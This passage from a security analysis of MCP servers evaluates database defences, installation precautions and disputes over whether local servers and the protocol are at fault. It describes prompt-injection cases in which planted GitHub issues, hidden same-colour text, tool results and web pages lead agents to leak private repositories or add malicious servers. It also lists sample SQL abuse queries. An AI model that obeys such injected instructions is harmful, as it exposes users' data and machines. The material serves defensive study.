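| `SELECT 1; CREATE TABLE hi (id int)` | allowed | allowed | stopped | stopped |
| `COMMIT; CREATE TABLE hi (id int)` | stopped | allowed | stopped | stopped |
| `SELECT 1 AS id INTO hi` | allowed | allowed | allowed | stopped |
| `SELECT pg_sleep (1)` | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
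| `SELECT id FROM books WHERE title = 'Sleep'` | allowed | stopped | allowed | allowed |

The text filter performs worst. It misses `pg_sleep` if there is a space before the bracket, yet it blocks a harmless search for a book called "Sleep". Two of the five abusive queries in the same Snyk guide also pass unchanged. They read other sessions' queries and the server's settings.

The one-statement rule is sound and would have protected Xata's read-only transaction, but Snyk's code for it has a bug. The code turns every query into a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to one command, but gives them all the name `single-query`. The Node.js library for PostgreSQL doesn't allow a name to be reused for different text on the same connection, so the first query works and the next different one fails. To avoid this, each distinct query needs its own name.

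The read-only account is the strongest of these defences, because PostgreSQL checks what a statement tries to do and ignores how it is written. A new account has no access to existing tables until someone grants it, and Snyk's sample grants only `SELECT` on two of them. (The table assumes a database created under PostgreSQL 15 or later. Older ones usually let every account create tables in the default schema, and the administrator has to remove that right.)

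Snyk then adds a statement that is supposed to take away dangerous functions:

```
REVOKE EXECUTE ON ALL FUNCTIONS IN SCHEMA pg_catalog FROM mcp_readonly;
```

This has practically no effect. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, `PUBLIC`, meaning every account, has the right to execute functions by default. *checking your privileges* (2024), an article about PostgreSQL permissions, explains that `REVOKE` only removes an existing grant and can't record a prohibition. The new account never received its own grant, so `REVOKE` has nothing to remove, and the account can still call the functions through `PUBLIC`. *Utility of GRANT EXECUTE* (Fuhr and Mackay, 2006) shows that users were running into this twenty years ago.

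Revoking the same rights from `PUBLIC` would make ordinary queries fail for everyone except administrators, because even the equals sign in `WHERE id = 1` depends on a function in `pg_catalog`. An administrator worried about `pg_terminate_backend` can instead revoke access to that one function from `PUBLIC` and grant it back to the accounts that need it.

For most functions this isn't necessary. In the PostgreSQL mailing list thread *Why is EXECUTE granted to PUBLIC for all routines?* (Lane and Morland, 2022), Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, argued that an ordinary function is no security concern because it can do nothing its caller couldn't do directly. If a read-only account calls a function that updates a table, PostgreSQL refuses the update. The exception is a function marked `SECURITY DEFINER`, which runs with its owner's rights and may therefore write on behalf of an account that can't.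 The administrator should check who can execute these functions before connecting a model to a database.

Snyk's strictest option removes free-form queries. The server stores a short list of approved queries, and the model chooses one by name and fills in the values, much as clients choose from a fixed list of resources in Tal's tutorial. The server would reject every test query above unless the developer had put it on the list. However, the model can no longer answer questions the developer didn't foresee, and answering those is the main reason to connect a model to a database.

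## Tal's wider advice and how his work was received

Fixing a server's code is mostly its author's job, but people who install the server can also take precautions. Tal ends his December article by recommending that they scan the tool descriptions and the code, pin versions, and avoid approving tool calls blindly. In his Codehooks article for Node.js Security, he adds code review, minimal privileges and disposable environments. He offers no evidence of how well these precautions work, but other researchers have published enough to give a fair idea.

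### What the precautions prevent and miss

Minimal privileges limit what an attack can reach, but they don't stop it. Sam Morrow's catalogue of demonstrated MCP attacks, *mcp-security-workshop* (2026), includes one from May 2025, when Invariant Labs planted instructions in an issue on a public GitHub repository. When an agent reviewed the issues through GitHub's own MCP server, it copied material from the user's private repositories into a public pull request. An access token limited to the public repository would have kept the agent from reading the private ones. But a developer who wants help with a private repository has to grant access to it, so a limited token then protects only the developer's other private repositories.

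Isolation works in a similar way. If Tal's npm server ran in a container, his `touch` command would create a file in the container's own file system instead of on the laptop. The container doesn't protect any keys or folders that the user gives it, and it doesn't help if the flaw is outside it. Morrow lists the server node-code-sandbox-mcp, which ran a model's code inside Docker containers. The server itself passed unchecked text to a shell, so an attacker could bypass the container.

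Tal's own Docker advice has a security gap. Snyk's *5 Best Practices for Building MCP Servers*, which he wrote in May 2025, recommends containers mainly because they save users from setting up Node.js or Python. His GitHub guide, *Awesome MCP Best Practices*, tells users to start the container with `docker run -p 3000:3000`. By default, Docker accepts connections to that port from other machines on the network. Writing `-p 127.0.0.1:3000:3000` limits access to the user's own computer. The sample container also runs the server as the administrator account, contrary to his advice on minimal privileges.

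Code review can catch a careless `exec` in a small server, but it covers only the version the reviewer read. The npm package postmark-mcp, which posed as an email service's official server, worked as expected for fifteen versions before version 1.0.16 added a line that sent the attacker a copy of every outgoing email. Popularity can't replace review. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and found practically no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of warnings.

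Pinning means staying on a chosen version until you decide to change it. It would have protected existing users of postmark-mcp, but anyone who first installed version 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious code. Pinning also keeps old bugs in place, so users still need to make regular, deliberate updates. It does little for a server that runs on someone else's machine, because the operator can change the code at any time. Kraishan found that 370 of 8,900 servers with more than one published version had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a client has no way to check. He suggests that clients store the host and a fingerprint of the package, and warn the user when either changes.

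How much work code scanning saves depends on the scanner. Kraishan checked 42 of his scanner's command injection warnings by hand, and only 7 were right. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, did much better with rules for the code scanner Semgrep. Of the 41 flagged servers they checked, 37 had a real flaw. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Li and Gao's sample covered several kinds of flaw. Neither study covers Snyk's scanner.

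Scanning tool descriptions addresses poisoned tools, which code scanners aren't built to find. A scanner can read text that even a careful user can't see. Trail of Bits hid instructions from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's terminal-based coding agent, by giving the text the same colour as its background. But the security firm CyberArk also got instructions to a model through tool results, error messages, resources and logs, which a scan at installation would miss. It would also miss the malicious Jira ticket in Tal's example.

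Asking a person to approve each call works only if the person pays attention. Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, pointed out that a malicious server can keep sending permission requests until the user gives in and clicks "Always Allow". Morrow suggests approving low-risk calls automatically and always asking about dangerous ones, which seems more realistic than expecting people to study every request.

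Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, tested adding security warnings to the descriptions of legitimate tools, a precaution Tal doesn't mention. They used GPT-4o, now an old model, and 792 malicious prompts. With no defence, 56.6% of attacks succeeded. Warnings about each tool's specific risk cut this to 6.7%, and combining them with a step that made the model reconsider its calls cut it to 0.04%. Warnings about the wrong risk worked nearly as well as the right ones, at 9.9%, so much of the effect may come from making the model more cautious in general. Every prompt in the benchmark was malicious, so the results don't show how many legitimate requests a more cautious model would refuse.

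Tal promotes Snyk's products in his advice on scanning. In the May article, he writes, "My recommendation is to use Snyk" for code and dependencies. He recommends MCP-scan for descriptions, without telling readers that Snyk owns it. Semgrep is an alternative for code, and his other precautions don't require anything from Snyk.

### Advisories, talks and GitHub stars

Public advisories cover seven servers in which Tal found flaws, and five of the seven have a listed fix, which is the best evidence that people took his findings seriously. That rate is close to what Shi and colleagues found when they studied 53 disclosed flaws in MCP servers, probably including some of his. Maintainers had tried to repair 41 of the 53. The repairs took 37 days on average, and four of the repairs didn't work.

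The two servers without a listed fix are GitHub Kanban and ExecuteAutomation's database server. Kanban has since received a second CVE, CVE-2026-0756, for putting issue numbers and other fields into shell commands, much as Tal reported in 2025. According to *mcp-security-workshop*, no patched version existed in early 2026, which is a reason to distrust version 0.4.0.

Conference organisers have given Tal a platform, though not all of them are independent of him. His 2025 talk was at AI Native DevCon, run by the software company Tessl, which also published his December article. Tessl's founder, Guy Podjarny, co-founded Snyk and wrote a book with Tal. Tessl's registry of add-ons for AI agents displays security ratings by Snyk, for example on the page for jbvc's *MCP Server Best Practices*. Tal's place at MCPCon (2026), held in Amsterdam on 17 and 18 September, is better evidence of wider interest,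 as speakers there included staff from Anthropic and GitHub.

Other researchers cite his findings, but not always under his name. Morrow, who leads development of GitHub's MCP server according to MCPCon, includes the create-mcp-server-stdio flaw in his catalogue and credits it to "Community researchers". The advisory he links to ends with "Disclosed by Liran Tal". (He also credits Snyk Labs with the Jira attack, which was Zenity Labs' work.)

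Tal's MCP projects have a modest following on GitHub. On 25 August 2026 his profile showed 80 stars for *Awesome MCP Best Practices* and 84 for ls-mcp, compared with about 1,800 for npq, his older tool for checking npm packages before installation. A year earlier, ecosyste.ms listed 58 stars and 370 downloads in a month for ls-mcp. His own MCP posts do not seem to have prompted a substantial Hacker News thread.

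*ls-mcp* is the more useful of the two projects for security. It searches a developer's computer for configured MCP servers, shows which ones are running and flags credentials that their settings may expose. It isn't presented as a way to check the servers' code, but it helps developers find forgotten servers so they can review or remove them.

*Awesome MCP Best Practices* is mostly about naming and designing tools. Its security section covers only outdated dependencies, and its section on clients still reads "TBD". One of its design tips carries a risk. Tal found that models stop trying when a search tool returns "not found", so he advises returning other relevant data instead. Mastra's folder suggestions, which exposed his home directory, followed a similar approach. Tal makes an exception for sensitive data, but Mastra's developers presumably didn't know that their suggestions could contain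 any.

### Whether a flaw in a local server counts

Some maintainers don't accept that a local server can have this kind of vulnerability. OX Security's *New MCP Security Flaws* describes three reports the firm made in late 2025. The maintainers of kubectl-mcp-server, which manages clusters of containers, patched its flaw. Archon, a platform for managing AI agents, let a web page steal stored keys, and its maintainers replied that it was "meant to just be a local app right now".

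The third report was about Microsoft's MarkItDown server, which converts documents to Markdown and would read any file on the machine. Microsoft told OX Security that this was "working as designed". The server has the same privileges as the user who starts it, and by default it accepts connections only from the same computer.

Microsoft has a point that a program gains no new power by reading a file its user could already open, and nobody calls an ordinary file viewer vulnerable for doing so. Tal had already argued the other side in his May 2025 article for Snyk on command injection. The server runs with its user's privileges on a laptop full of keys and credentials, but text from a stranger may determine how it uses those privileges.

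This would be hard to settle with one rule for all local servers, because their tools are supposed to do different things. MarkItDown is meant to read files, so the sensible response is to restrict which files it can reach. Looking up a package or commenting on an issue doesn't require running arbitrary commands, so the servers Tal reported had bugs by any ordinary standard, even if only their owners could connect to them.

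Running a server locally also doesn't fully protect it if it listens on a network port, because the browser on the same computer loads pages written by strangers. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a malicious page tricks the browser into treating a local server as part of the attacker's site. According to *mcp-security-workshop*, Oligo Security used a web page to create a file on a computer running MCP Inspector, Anthropic's debugging tool. Anthropic's fix added authentication. Servers that use standard input and output aren't exposed to DNS rebinding.

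### How common the flaws are

Tal doesn't estimate how many servers have the flaws he describes. The best-known early figure comes from Equixly's *MCP Servers* (March 2025), in which the security-testing company reported command injection in 43% of the servers it tested. Equixly says the servers were among the most popular but doesn't list them or say how many it tested. It also reports 30% for unrestricted fetching of web addresses, 22% for path traversal and 5% for other problems. These figures add up to exactly 100%, which would be unlikely if they were shares of servers, since one server can have several flaws. They look more like shares of the flaws found, in which case the 43% doesn't measure how many servers were vulnerable.

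Kraishan's census gives a far lower number. His scanner flagged command or code injection in 152 of 14,353 servers, or 1.06%. Only about one in six warnings was right, so he corrects this to 0.18%, or roughly 25 servers. His estimate has weaknesses too. He alone judged the warnings, the scanner read at most 40 files per repository, and half the servers had one star or none, so few people may use them. He also didn't look for path traversal or faulty read-only checks. Still, his result is very hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly half of all MCP servers have a command injection flaw.

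Tal's claims about which flaws people find are better supported. Of the 53 disclosed flaws that Shi and colleagues collected, 27 were command injection and 9 were path traversal. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) used a stricter filter that left 24 cases, and the same two categories were again among the most common. But disclosed flaws partly reflect what researchers look for, and command injection is easy to search for and demonstrate.

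Missing authentication may be the more common problem. It was the largest category in Kraishan's census, at 6.8% of servers after correction. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, the standard way to authorise access. Tal mentions missing authentication only in passing and barely covers it in his work on local servers.

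### OX Security's case against the protocol

In April 2026 OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* placed the blame higher up. The firm called the problem "an architectural design decision" by Anthropic and said that it exposed more than 150 million downloads. The decision concerns how a client starts a local server. As bdtechtalks explains in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the client receives a command and runs it. Tal's npm tutorial for Snyk has a typical example:

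```
"command": "node",
"args": ["/Users/lirantal/projects/repos/mcp-server-npm"]
```

Anyone who can change these lines can make the client run a different program. That program doesn't have to be an MCP server, because the client must start it before it can check whether the program supports the protocol.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several ways to change MCP server settings. Some web applications, such as LangFlow, let visitors add an MCP server through a settings page, which lets them choose a command for the application's machine to run. Flowise and Upsonic allowed only approved programs such as `npx`, but the `-c` option in `npx` runs any command. In the code editor Windsurf, hidden instructions in a web page could make the model add a malicious server to the settings without asking the user.

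These attacks work without a bug in any MCP server, and Tal's main remedy, `execFile`, doesn't help when the attacker supplies the command itself. The application has to control who can edit the settings, and it has to ask the user before it starts anything new.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol. OX Security lists Anthropic and LangChain, which makes a framework for AI applications, among the companies that called the behaviour expected. Their reasons included that the feature exists to run programs and that developers who build on it are responsible for what they pass to it. The security company ARMO also objected to OX's framing, because VS Code and other developer tools run commands from settings files too. ARMO sees the main issue as how well each tool checks that the user trusts the file. For example, the command-line tool direnv prompts the user again after every edit, while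 VS Code prompts once per folder.

Anthropic and ARMO have the better argument about the protocol. LangFlow's mistake was to let strangers fill in a field meant for the machine's owner, and a download count doesn't show how many installations do that. But OX did find serious flaws in applications. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* reports that OX ran commands on six companies' live services and obtained ten CVE numbers. Safer defaults in Anthropic's software kit would help, whoever is to blame, because so many developers make the same mistake.

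OX Security also lists Tal's create-mcp-server-stdio report as an earlier finding of "this same core issue", which is a stretch. Tal objected to a tool that put a port number into a shell command, and that code would be just as unsafe however the client started the server.
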